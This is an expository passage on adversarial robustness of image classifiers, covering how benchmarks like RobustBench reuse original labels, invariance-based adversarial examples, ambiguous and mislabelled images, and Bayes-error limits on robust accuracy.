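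Human labels also have limits as a standard. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people experienced in attacking models labelled 600 attempts, and a panel of three automated evaluators agreed with them on 89.0%. The panel missed 11.4% of the successful attacks in cyber and 33% in biology. The labellers were not subject specialists, so some of the disagreements in biology may be their errors. A second, blind round of labelling re-examined every disagreement, but it would take a biologist or an experiment to determine whether a model's biology instructions work.

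## When a small change alters the true label

Getting a new label for every altered input is slow and expensive, so image benchmarks reuse the label of the original. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs this way. It uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of the 10,000 test images for which no attack finds an x′ that the classifier gives a label other than the original. Adversarial training also reuses the original label and teaches the network to give it to the attacked image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines adversarial examples by the same corrupted-instance condition.

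The practice works as long as the true label stays the same throughout the ball. If an attack turns a 3 into an image that everyone reads as a 5, the benchmark still uses 3 as the correct label, so it counts an answer of 5 as an error and an answer of 3 as a success.

### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, set out to produce such images. They define an invariance-based adversarial example as an x′ within the budget that people label differently from x but the classifier labels the same. A classifier that was right about x is therefore wrong about x′. Of the three basic definitions, only the error-region definition counts this mistake, as in the ten-input example when an attacker moved input 5 to 6.

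For each test digit, their attack on MNIST rotates, shifts and stretches training digits of other classes until it finds a close match, then changes the test digit to look more like that match. It doesn't use a classifier. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of people agreed on a label other than the original one.

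| Alteration | Success of the automated attack | Success of hand editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| A few pixels changed completely (26 of 784 on average, when successful) | 55% | – |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.4 can bring a black pixel and a white one to within 0.2 of each other, so the altered image may keep little of the original digit.

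Tramèr and colleagues then gave the successfully altered digits to several classifiers. The table compares two scores at a budget of 0.3. ABS and Binary-ABS are earlier defences.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, by original labels | Agreement with people on relabelled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

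The last column uses only about 21 images, so the exact percentages mean little, but the order of the classifiers is reversed. At 0.4, which had more relabelled digits, the undefended network agreed with people on 51% of them, and no defended network did so on more than 27%.

One of the networks they tested came with a proof from its developers that, for 87% of test digits, it gives the correct original label to every image within 0.4. On the 100 automated alterations at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-edited digits. A program that always repeated the original label would do about as well, since people had changed their answer on 37% of the automated alterations and 88% of the hand-edited digits. The proof is correct, but the constant answer it guarantees is wrong for many of the images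 it covers.

Networks adversarially trained with smaller budgets matched people's labels more often on relabelled digits, but even those trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse on these digits than an undefended network. Also rotating and shifting the training digits improved the match with people's labels, though not to the undefended network's level.

Ordinary tests don't reveal these mistakes because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and the test set contains nothing like the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues explain the effect with a simple task. The true label is the sign of one feature, which is always 1/2 or −1/2. A second feature is always 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in, say, 95% of the data. A classifier that uses only the sign of the second feature has a robust accuracy of 95% at a budget of 0.99, because changes of that size can't flip the sign. But a change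 of just over 0.5 to the first feature flips the true label, so an attacker can make this classifier wrong on every input. MNIST has similar features. For example, the number of bright pixels is a good predictor of the digit 8 and is barely affected by changes of 0.4, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8.

A better measure of distance would help if it placed every image with the same true label as x closer to x than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as finding a perfect classifier. Anyone who had the distance could classify every image by comparing it with one labelled example per class and choosing the label of the closest. A perfect classifier could also be used to define such a distance, as 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

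### Photographs that no longer match their labels

The usual budget for photographs is much smaller than 0.3. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three percentage points above the previous record. To find out whether this budget preserves labels, three members of the team then labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong, and afterwards the clean versions.

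Judged by the original labels, the three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. This figure estimates how often people would agree with the benchmark's labels on images made to fool this particular network. It does not measure how robust people are, because the three labellers all belonged to the research team, the assumption about the other images is generous, and the attacks were not designed to fool people.

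OpenAI's GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues treated an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. Some show no clear object. On about 280 of the invalid images (39%), most of the people gave the same answer as the network, yet that answer counted as an error on the benchmark. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

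This correction addresses only one of the two scoring mistakes, because Bartoldson and colleagues inspected only the images on which the network had failed. For some of the other 7,371 images, a change within the budget may alter the true label without changing the network's answer. AutoAttack doesn't search for such changes, because the network's answer is still correct under the original label. The 79.49% therefore doesn't measure robustness under the error-region definition.

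Invalid images may also become more common as classifiers improve. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) attacked ordinary and adversarially trained networks, allowing much larger perturbations than usual. To a person, the images that fooled the ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the originals, whereas those that fooled the adversarially trained networks often looked like another class. When a network uses the same features as people, an attacker has to change what people see. A list of invalid images made with one network would therefore be wrong for the next.

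Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted from them that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training images. They attributed this ceiling to invalid images, since it matches their estimate of human robust accuracy. The match is suggestive, but the curves extend far beyond any network they trained, and the human estimate comes from attacks on a single network.

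### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 92.20% of clean images and none under attack at 8/255. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 79.57% of clean images and 41.93% under the same attack. A later network by Bartoldson and colleagues was more accurate than either one on clean and attacked images, so part of this loss came from the training methods of the time.

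Tsipras and colleagues also describe the task that Dohmatob borrowed, on which no classifier can avoid the loss. In their version, the first feature matches the label y (+1 or −1, equally often) 95% of the time instead of 70%. As before, an attacker can shift each of the 10,000 weak features by 0.06, which makes them look as if the label were −y.

An attacked input whose first feature is right then looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose first feature is wrong, so a classifier must give both the same answer, which is right for only one of them. About 95% of attacked inputs are of the first kind, and only 5% of clean inputs are of the second. A classifier can therefore gain at most 95/5 = 19 percentage points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy it loses. With 99% clean accuracy, its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

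The definitions so far compare the classifier's answer on x′ with y, the label of the original input. Suggala and colleagues instead count a change only if it keeps the true label the same and makes a correct answer wrong. They take the true labels from a reference classifier g, such as human vision. They prove that if g is Bayes-optimal, minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of the adversarial risk defined this way gives a Bayes-optimal classifier, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and this kind of robustness.

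They do not apply their risk to the example of Tsipras and colleagues. The calculation is short, and the last two columns give the risk for two choices of g.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Risk if g is Bayes-optimal | Risk if g copies the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first feature | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Averages the other features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 95% | 95% |
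| Bayes-optimal | 99.95% | 0.6% | 0 | 94% |

If g is Bayes-optimal, the trade-off disappears. The shift that sharply lowers the Bayes-optimal classifier's score also changes the label g assigns, so it no longer counts as adversarial, and the most accurate classifier has no adversarial risk.

The averaging classifier still has a risk of 95%, although it agrees with g on 99.87% of inputs. When the first feature is +1 and the other features point slightly towards −1, g still outputs +1, but the averaging classifier outputs −1. The two disagree only in that narrow range, but an attacker can move nearly every input with a correct first feature into it. The slightly tilted equator was vulnerable for a similar reason.

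If g copies the first feature, the trade-off returns. No change of 0.06 alters g's answer, so the attack on the Bayes-optimal classifier counts fully toward its adversarial risk. Suggala and colleagues expect a trade-off whenever g is not Bayes-optimal, because low ordinary error and agreement with g then conflict. In this example, copying the first feature is better once adversarial risk is given more than about a twentieth of the weight of ordinary error.

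The task specifies how y and the features vary together but not the true label of an altered input, so it doesn't determine which g is right. If the first feature stood for an animal's shape and the others for faint patterns in the pixels, people would probably label an altered input by the first feature, and the accurate classifier's bad score would be justified.

Suggala and colleagues also studied the usual corrupted-instance risk. It creates no trade-off between robustness and accuracy if some Bayes-optimal rule gives the same answer everywhere within the budget of each input. They simulated two blocks of data, separated by a gap of 2, with 30% of the labels in each block wrong. Training for robustness left the error at 30% for budgets up to 1, but the error could rise at larger budgets. They cite user studies suggesting that CIFAR-10 fails this condition at a budget of 0.1, but do not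 settle whether it holds at commonly used budgets. The invalid images of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that some photographs fail it at 8/255, or about 0.03.

Computing this risk requires knowing g's answer throughout every ball, just as the error-region definition requires knowing c's. The risk also excludes every change that alters the true label, so the certified network's mistakes on relabelled digits do not add to it.

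### Radii that depend on the data

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, keep ordinary labels but drop the fixed budget. In their example, two points with different labels lie 0.2 apart on the left of a plane, and two others lie 1.1 apart on the right. No classifier can be robust on the left pair at a budget above 0.1. A straight boundary is robust at 0.1, but it passes within 0.1 of a point on the right, where the margin could be 0.55. They also show that a fixed budget slightly too large can make the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs.

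Their adaptive loss uses the largest ball around x on which the Bayes-optimal classifier's label stays the same, instead of a fixed budget. The classifier h fails on x if it mislabels x or if its label changes anywhere in that ball. They assign inputs that D never produces the label of the closer class. The Bayes-optimal classifier then never fails because of a label change, so its adaptive loss equals its ordinary error.

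On the ten inputs, the perfect classifier has an adaptive loss of 0 and the constant one has a loss of 0.5, both of which are right. The classifier that switches at 8 also has a loss of 0.5, which seems harsh. It mislabels 6 and 7, and it fails on 8, 9 and 10 because the true label stays 1 down to 6. Input 5 does not count as a failure, although the classifier wrongly keeps its answer when an attacker moves 5 to 6. The loss penalises a classifier for changing its answer too soon but not for changing it too late, which is the kind of mistake that Tramèr and colleagues found.

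Computing the adaptive loss requires the Bayes-optimal classifier, which nobody has for photographs. Chowdhury and Urner therefore propose a version that needs only a labelled sample. It places a ball around each example, with a radius of half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, so balls with different labels never overlap. A training algorithm can then give random points in each ball the label of the example at its centre. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained this way still reaches any desired accuracy with enough data, provided that each input has only one possible label.

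Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, extend the Bayes-optimal classifier in much the same way. Every input that D can produce keeps its Bayes-optimal label, and every other input takes the label of the nearest input that D can produce. They call the result the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes-optimal classifier. Around each x, its prediction must stay the same at all points that are closer to x than to any possible input with a different label. Unlike a ball around x, this region can extend further in some directions than in others.

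The classifier meets this requirement without losing any accuracy, and no equally accurate classifier can give the same label throughout a strictly larger region around every x. It can also be learned with a common method that labels an input by a vote among its k nearest training examples. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that this method approaches their classifier if k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples, but shrinks toward zero as a fraction of that number. For some tasks, the method fails if k grows more slowly.

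This approach needs true labels only for inputs that D produces. It labels all other inputs by distance and provides no way to detect where c disagrees. For example, if D produces only strings whose first three bits are equal, the neighbourhood-preserving classifier is the majority vote of those bits. If the true label is the first bit, this classifier has an error-region risk of 1, and more data from D would never reveal the mistake.

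The distances Yang and colleagues measured suggest that the same thing happens with real images. Half the smallest distance they found for an MNIST test digit is 0.406, so Chowdhury and Urner's rule would copy each test digit's label to everything within 0.4 of it. That includes the hand-edited digits, 88% of which people had relabelled. For CIFAR-10 test images, the radius would be at least 0.11, more than three times the perturbation limit at which Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images. A radius based on distances between labelled images is too large on both datasets, because people change their answers long before an altered image gets close to a real image of another class.

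## Ambiguous inputs

Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit as relabelled only if at least 70% of people agreed on the new label. Some images never get that much agreement. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, and careful people with unlimited time can still disagree about whether one shows a cat or a dog. It is then unclear which answers from a classifier would be wrong.

For such images, researchers replace the single label c(x) with a label distribution, the share of annotators who choose each label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected label distributions for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and called the dataset CIFAR-10H. About 2,500 online workers chose among the ten classes with no time limit, giving 511,400 answers, or about 51 per image. Most of the disagreement falls on about 30% of the images.

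Suppose 55% of annotators call an image x a cat and 45% call it a dog. An attacker changes the pixels slightly, and 48% of annotators call the altered image x′ a cat while 52% call it a dog. The table compares four ways to judge a classifier that answers "cat" for both images.

| Response to disagreement | Standard for x | Standard for x′ | Is "cat" wrong on x′? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most common label | Cat | Dog | Yes |
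| Add an "ambiguous" label for anything below two-thirds | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Only if the classifier has to answer "ambiguous" |
| Exclude images without agreement | None | None | Nobody counts it |
| Score against the whole distribution | 55% / 45% | 48% / 52% | Partly, depending on its confidence |

### The most common label

Taking the most common label gives an ordinary function c, so all the earlier definitions and theorems apply. However, a classifier that is right about x cannot avoid adversarial examples under every definition, because x′ is an adversarial example under the error-region definition if the classifier still answers "cat" there, and under the other two if it switches to "dog".

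The majority label for an ambiguous image can depend on who is on the panel. If 55% of all people would say "cat", a panel of 51 has about a 76% chance of a majority for "cat", and a panel of five, the size Song and colleagues used, has a 59% chance. Detecting the attacker's change from 55% to 48% with reasonable reliability would take about 800 annotators per image.

Treating "cat" as wrong on x′ also seems harsh when 48% of people would give the same answer. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) keeps the single label but penalizes mistakes less on images that people disagree about. For example, if the penalty is the difference between the shares of people choosing each label, "cat" on x′ gets a penalty of 0.04, while a mistake on a unanimous image gets 1. The attacker then gains almost nothing by reversing the majority.

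### An "ambiguous" label

*Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) sorts pairs of an image and a label into three groups. A pair is a "clear yes" if at least 66% of raters find the label in the image, a "clear no" if at least 66% do not, and "ambiguous" otherwise. Under a similar rule, x and x′ are both ambiguous, so the attacker has not changed the true label.

But the rule creates new boundaries. An image with 67% for "cat" is a cat, and a tiny change that lowers the share to 65% makes it ambiguous. If the classifier has to answer "ambiguous" on exactly the right images, it now has two boundaries to get wrong, one on each side of the ambiguous images.

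Accepting either "cat" or "dog" on an ambiguous image helps much more. In the example of the slightly tilted equator, mistakes on one input in a billion were enough for an error-region risk of at least 99.8%. All those mistakes lie within about 3 × 10⁻⁹ of the true equator. If we call that strip ambiguous and accept either answer there, the error region is empty and the risk is zero, even though only about eight inputs in 100 million have become ambiguous. The mistake about the panda would still count as an error, because nobody thinks the altered photograph might show a gibbon.

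### Excluding images without agreement

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any image. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker wins by finding an image that clearly shows one of the two objects but that the model confidently labels as the other. People have to judge every submission because there is no original image from which to take the label.

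An image counts only if at least three raters look at it and all of them answer "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other. To give either answer, a rater must also be confident that no other rater will guess the opposite. The object must be real, complete, unobstructed and at least half the size of the image. These conditions exclude some images whose subject everyone could name, such as a photograph of a toy bird.

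Asking raters to predict one another's answers matters because there are only three votes. If raters just had to choose between "cat" and "dog", all three would agree about x 26% of the time. Adding raters would make the rule stricter, perhaps too strict. An image that 99% of people call a cat gets a unanimous vote from three raters 97% of the time, but from 51 raters only 60% of the time. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports that annotators were unanimous on just 35.7% of the CIFAR-10H images, so a contest that required all 51 raters to agree would discard almost two-thirds of that test set.

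The excluded share can be large even with a looser rule. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* studied image-label pairs that people had submitted to a challenge for finding images that models get wrong. Only 61.5% of the pairs were a clear yes or no. The other 38.5% have no human consensus for a model to contradict, and the study measured how adversarial a pair was only for the clear ones. Six models all disagreed with the human consensus on 710 of the 6,564 clear pairs.

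Excluding ambiguous inputs works best for tasks that have few of them. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles partly because people can reliably tell them apart in any image, and they note that a model that never makes a confident mistake may be possible only for unambiguous tasks. A classifier of cats and dogs could pass a test that excludes ambiguous images and still be given many of them in use.

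Researchers who evaluate harmful text have tried a similar approach. *A Coin Flip for Safety* selects a set of requests, called ReliableBench, on which automated judges are most accurate, and finds that the judges' accuracy falls as more requests are added. The paper could not select requests by the judges' agreement alone, because agreement had no clear relationship with accuracy across 100 kinds of request. The bird-or-bicycle contest does not have this problem because the raters' agreement defines the correct label.

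### The whole distribution

Many classifiers give each label a probability, which can be compared directly with the annotators' shares. Peterson and colleagues use the cross-entropy,

loss = − Σ (share of annotators choosing y) · log (classifier's probability for y),

where the sum covers all labels y. The loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the shares. These are the values for three classifiers:

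| Classifier's output | Loss on x | Loss on x′ |
|---|---|---|
| 55% cat on both images | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 99% cat on both images | 2.08 | 2.40 |
| 99% cat on x, 99% dog on x′ | 2.08 | 2.22 |

The lowest possible loss on x′ is 0.69, so the classifier that stays at 55% is almost perfect on both images. The other two do badly because they are overconfident, and whether they follow the change in the majority makes little difference to their loss. If people's answers shift gradually between cats and dogs, a good classifier can shift gradually too, and crossing 50% has no special significance.

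However, this score does not determine whether x′ is an adversarial example. Someone would have to set a threshold for how much extra loss counts, and a system that must act on one label still has to choose one.

The share of annotators who choose "cat" is also not the probability that the animal is a cat. If every annotator thought a cat was 60% likely, all of them would choose "cat" and the share would be 100%. Annotators can disagree for different reasons. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog, and anyone who had seen the animal could say which it was. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) points to research in which annotators' backgrounds influence how they label politeness. There may be no further fact that would settle whether a sentence is polite.

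Training on label distributions does not by itself make a network robust. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network this way and attacked each by changing pixel values by up to 4/255. After a single-step attack, accuracy was higher than with ordinary labels for five types, lower for two and the same for one. The loss was roughly half as large as with ordinary labels. A stronger, multi-step attack reduced accuracy to 1%, compared with 0% for ordinary labels. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that the study also lacks a systematic comparison with label smoothing, which moves a little probability to the other labels without asking any annotators.

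Agreement among people is a fairer benchmark than 100% for classifiers that give one label. On x, two random annotators agree only 50.5% of the time, and no label matches more than 55% of annotators. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four classifiers choose different classes, and had ten people choose between those two classes for each image.

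The four classifiers matched people's answers about half the time on average, but the design guarantees this because exactly one of the two classifiers matches any answer a person gives. The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative. On average, they matched a person's answer 67.3% of the time, while two people gave the same answer 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues conclude that classifiers disagree with people substantially more than people disagree with each other.

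### Where classifiers make their mistakes

Disagreement among people also helps predict which images a classifier will get wrong. The earlier estimates of concentration did not account for this disagreement and treated the set of images that expands least as the error region. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that a learned classifier is unlikely to have such an error region.

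Their example has two equally common classes, each normally distributed around its own centre with the same spread in every direction. The true label is the class with the nearer centre. They prove that, among sets of a given probability, the one that expands least in the Euclidean norm is a half-space at the outer end of one class, far from the boundary.

For instance, suppose the centres are four standard deviations apart and the classifier's error is 5%. The half-space starts about 3.3 standard deviations from the boundary, among inputs that almost any sensible rule would label correctly. An attacker with a budget of half a standard deviation raises the error to 10.9%. A more typical classifier would misplace its boundary slightly. A shift of 0.74 standard deviations also gives an error of 5%, which the same attacker raises to 14.1%.

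To exclude unrealistic error regions, Zhang and Evans define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share choosing the dataset's label) + (largest share choosing any other label).

The value is 0 if everyone chooses the dataset's label, 1 if another label is as popular as the dataset's, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. If the dataset's label is "cat", x scores 0.90 and x′ scores 1.04. A value well above 1 suggests the dataset's label is wrong, so the measure reflects recording errors as well as ambiguity.

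On CIFAR-10H, more than 80% of images have a label uncertainty below 0.1, and about 2% have one above 0.7. The average is below 0.1. Zhang and Evans found that for each of the leading robust classifiers they examined from RobustBench, the misclassified images had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23. They also found that as networks became more accurate during training, the images they still misclassified had higher label uncertainty.

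They therefore repeated the search for the set that expands least, but accepted only sets with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For the maximum norm, their algorithm builds each set by adding one box at a time. It chooses the set using half of the test images and measures it on the other half.

At a budget of 8/255 and a clean error of 8%, this limits robust accuracy to about 82%. The half-space search, which ignores labels, gives a limit of about 90%. The best network at the time reached 66%. Of the 34 percentage points separating it from 100%, clean error accounts for 8, concentration for 2 and label uncertainty for another 8. These figures are consistent with Zhang and Evans's conclusion that label uncertainty matters more than concentration, but they leave 16 points, nearly half of the shortfall, unexplained.

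The 82% limit applies only to classifiers that misclassify at least 8% of clean images and whose mistakes have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. A more accurate classifier could exceed it, and so could one that made its mistakes on easier images. The search is also heuristic, so a better one might find a suitable set that expands less, in which case the true limit would be higher than 82%.

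Part of the difference between 90% and 82% may come from comparing two search methods. For sets chosen to hold at least 5% of the images, Zhang and Evans report that the box search gave a limit of 91.0% with the uncertainty condition and 92.4% without it. Repeated runs with the condition varied by about one percentage point.

Zhang and Evans use the error-region definition with a single true label for every image. Disagreement among people about an image's label affects which error regions their search accepts, but not what counts as an error. If the dataset labels x "cat", an answer of "dog" counts as a full error even if 45% of people would also say "dog".

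### Limits from Bayes error

The error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier, called the Bayes error, is the average of

1 − (probability of the most probable label).

If the shares for x were true probabilities, x would contribute 0.45. But annotators' shares may not be good enough for this. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) warns that putting label distributions directly into the formula can give unreasonably high estimates.

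Zhang and Sun use Bayes error to derive two upper limits on certified robust accuracy, each from a different definition. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which a classifier provably gives the correct label throughout the ball.

Their stricter definition combines the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions. The classifier h must give the label of x throughout the ball, and it must also be right about every neighbour that D can produce, whatever label that neighbour comes with. No classifier can satisfy this at an input with two possible labels, because x is in its own ball and any answer is wrong for one of its labels. An image with a 1% chance of a second label fails just as one with a 45% chance does. If we treated the CIFAR-10H vote shares as probabilities, one careless vote out of 51 would be enough to rule an image out, and no classifier could be robust on more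 than 35.7% of the test images, however small the budget.

A network's certified robust accuracy on Moons, a simple two-dimensional task with overlapping classes, was 84.24% under the usual definition and less than 10⁻⁷ under the stricter one. Zhang and Sun suggest that such large drops may be a reason to rethink the requirement.

Their best-known figure, a limit of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, uses only the corrupted-instance definition. The calculation has three steps:

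1. Spread the label of every input evenly over its ball. Where balls from different classes overlap, the labels mix, so the Bayes error rises or stays the same. On another two-dimensional task, it rose from 5.39% to 9.66%.
2. Find the most probable label at each point after the spreading, and count every input too close to a boundary between labels as lost.
3. For the remaining inputs, subtract the label uncertainty that is left.

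The best certified results rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which is still below the limit, and Zhang and Sun see the gap as room for further improvement.

Human disagreement accounts for only a small part of this limit. Before the spreading, the Bayes error was between 3.1% and 5.2% for the two image datasets Zhang and Sun studied, while the limit for CIFAR-10 implies a loss of about 32.5%. Most of the loss depends on how close the classes are to each other, and to calculate this they had to estimate the distribution of photographs. Their method places a smooth bump around each sample image and adds the bumps together, which gives only a rough estimate in 3,072 dimensions. The distances Yang and colleagues measured show that the samples themselves are much too far apart to overlap at this budget.

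The limit also conflicts with the results of Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. Every ball of radius 2/255 lies inside the corresponding ball of radius 8/255, so the network should do at least as well at the smaller budget. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so 73.71% may be too high. But the limit of 67.49% is too low unless the attacks missed adversarial examples for at least 6% of the test images.

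A weaker requirement is that h be right at most of the points in the ball rather than all of them. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that Bayes error still limits accuracy under this requirement, roughly as it does for full robustness in a much smaller ball.

### Letting the classifier abstain

If mistakes are more common on ambiguous images, a classifier could decline to classify them. Zhang and Evans tested this by letting an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network skip the 2% of test images with the highest label uncertainty, all above 0.7. On the remaining images, clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Skipping 2% of the images could have raised robust accuracy to 60.7% at most.

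The network loses some correct answers by skipping images. It had correctly classified about 120 of the 200 skipped images when they were unaltered, and about 30 even under attack. Correct answers on clean images fell from 89.7% to about 88.5% of all test images.

Zhang and Evans also decided when the network should abstain, using about 51 people's votes on each clean image. A deployed system has no such votes and receives only the altered image, on which people's votes might split differently.

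The classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute for human disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi compared human disagreement with the uncertainty of eight networks on CIFAR-10H and on a set of facial expressions. The rank correlations, which would be 1 if the orderings matched perfectly, ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight networks agreed but the annotators did not. This percentage is somewhat biased against the networks, because a group of 51 people is less likely to be unanimous than a group of eight, but the correlations do not have this problem.

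Zhang and Evans got a similar result when they used a network's predictions to look for doubtful labels. More than 30% of the images this method flagged had a human label uncertainty of zero.

*Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) proposes treating a prediction as ambiguous if it changes after a small change to the input or the model. In one example, five models accept an applicant and five equally good ones reject the same applicant, so a person should review the case. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it is different from people disagreeing about the correct label. The panda photograph is ambiguous by this test because a small change alters the network's answer, although no person doubts what it shows. An image that people disagree about would count as unambiguous if the models all gave the same stable answer.

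The rules of Brown and colleagues' contest let a model abstain on every adversarial image, but on no more than 20% of a private set of clean ones. An attacker therefore does not win by making the model abstain. In one of their examples, a home assistant can ask its owner to repeat a name, so abstaining is acceptable. But a driverless car still has to do something when its vision system abstains.

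## Noisy labels

An image can have a definite label that most people would get wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and found a sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper. The two snakes look nearly identical to non-experts. The team confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

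A mislabeled image has a true label, c(x), unlike a blurred picture that could show either a cat or a dog, but the dataset records a different label, y. Annotators may disagree about a mislabeled image, or they may all agree on the wrong species.

### One mislabelled image

The same dataset records the label "pier" for a photograph of a suspension bridge. Suppose a classifier h outputs "suspension bridge" for this photograph and for every image within the budget, and that this is the true label of all these images.

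| Definition | If the standard is the truth | If the standard is the record |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change | No adversarial example | No adversarial example, since it uses no label |
| Corrupted-instance | No adversarial example | Failure, even at x′ = x |
| Error-region | No adversarial example | Failure at x; no record exists for the rest of the ball |

A classifier that outputs "pier" for every image in the ball gets the opposite result in the last two rows. It passes a benchmark that uses the recorded label, although it is wrong about every image.

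Some studies attack only the images for which a classifier's answer matches the recorded label. They would leave the bridge out when testing h but include it when testing the classifier that answers "pier". On a benchmark that counts every image, a classifier that is always right has a robust accuracy of at most 100% minus the percentage of images with wrong labels.

### Wrong labels in test sets

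*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged examples to whose labels a trained model assigned low probability. Five online workers then checked each flagged example, except in the largest datasets, where they checked only a sample. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose only the recorded label.

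| Test set | Confirmed errors | Share of test set | Errors where most workers chose the same other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15 | 0.15% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |
| ImageNet | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |
| IMDB film reviews | 725 | 2.90% | 173 |

The last column counts the clearest recording mistakes. In the other cases, both suggested labels fitted, neither did, or the workers reached no majority, so some of those examples are ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

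The algorithm also missed errors. When experts checked a sample of ImageNet images that included unflagged ones, the estimated error rate rose to about 20%. Much of the increase comes from images that fit both labels. Without those images, the experts' figures imply a rate of about 9%.

Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the same images have wrong labels, including 3.8% that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of all the images show objects from several classes, but the recorded label counts as right if it names one of them. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared Volkov and colleagues' relabelling with an earlier one and found that the two agree for only 86% of images on whether the recorded label is right. The error rate is 11.1% by one and 15.7% by the other. For CIFAR-10, Guo counts a label as wrong if most human votes went to another class, which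 gives an error rate of 0.8%.

Wrong labels are especially common among the images that classifiers fail on. In one of Guo's tests, all 66 classifiers got the same 1,892 ImageNet images wrong, and about 61% of these images were mislabeled. A researcher who collects a network's failures to find naturally occurring adversarial examples will therefore also collect mislabeled images. Human review can keep the share of wrong labels from rising. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a network misclassified and people then reviewed. By one annotator's count, about 10% of its images have wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet itself.

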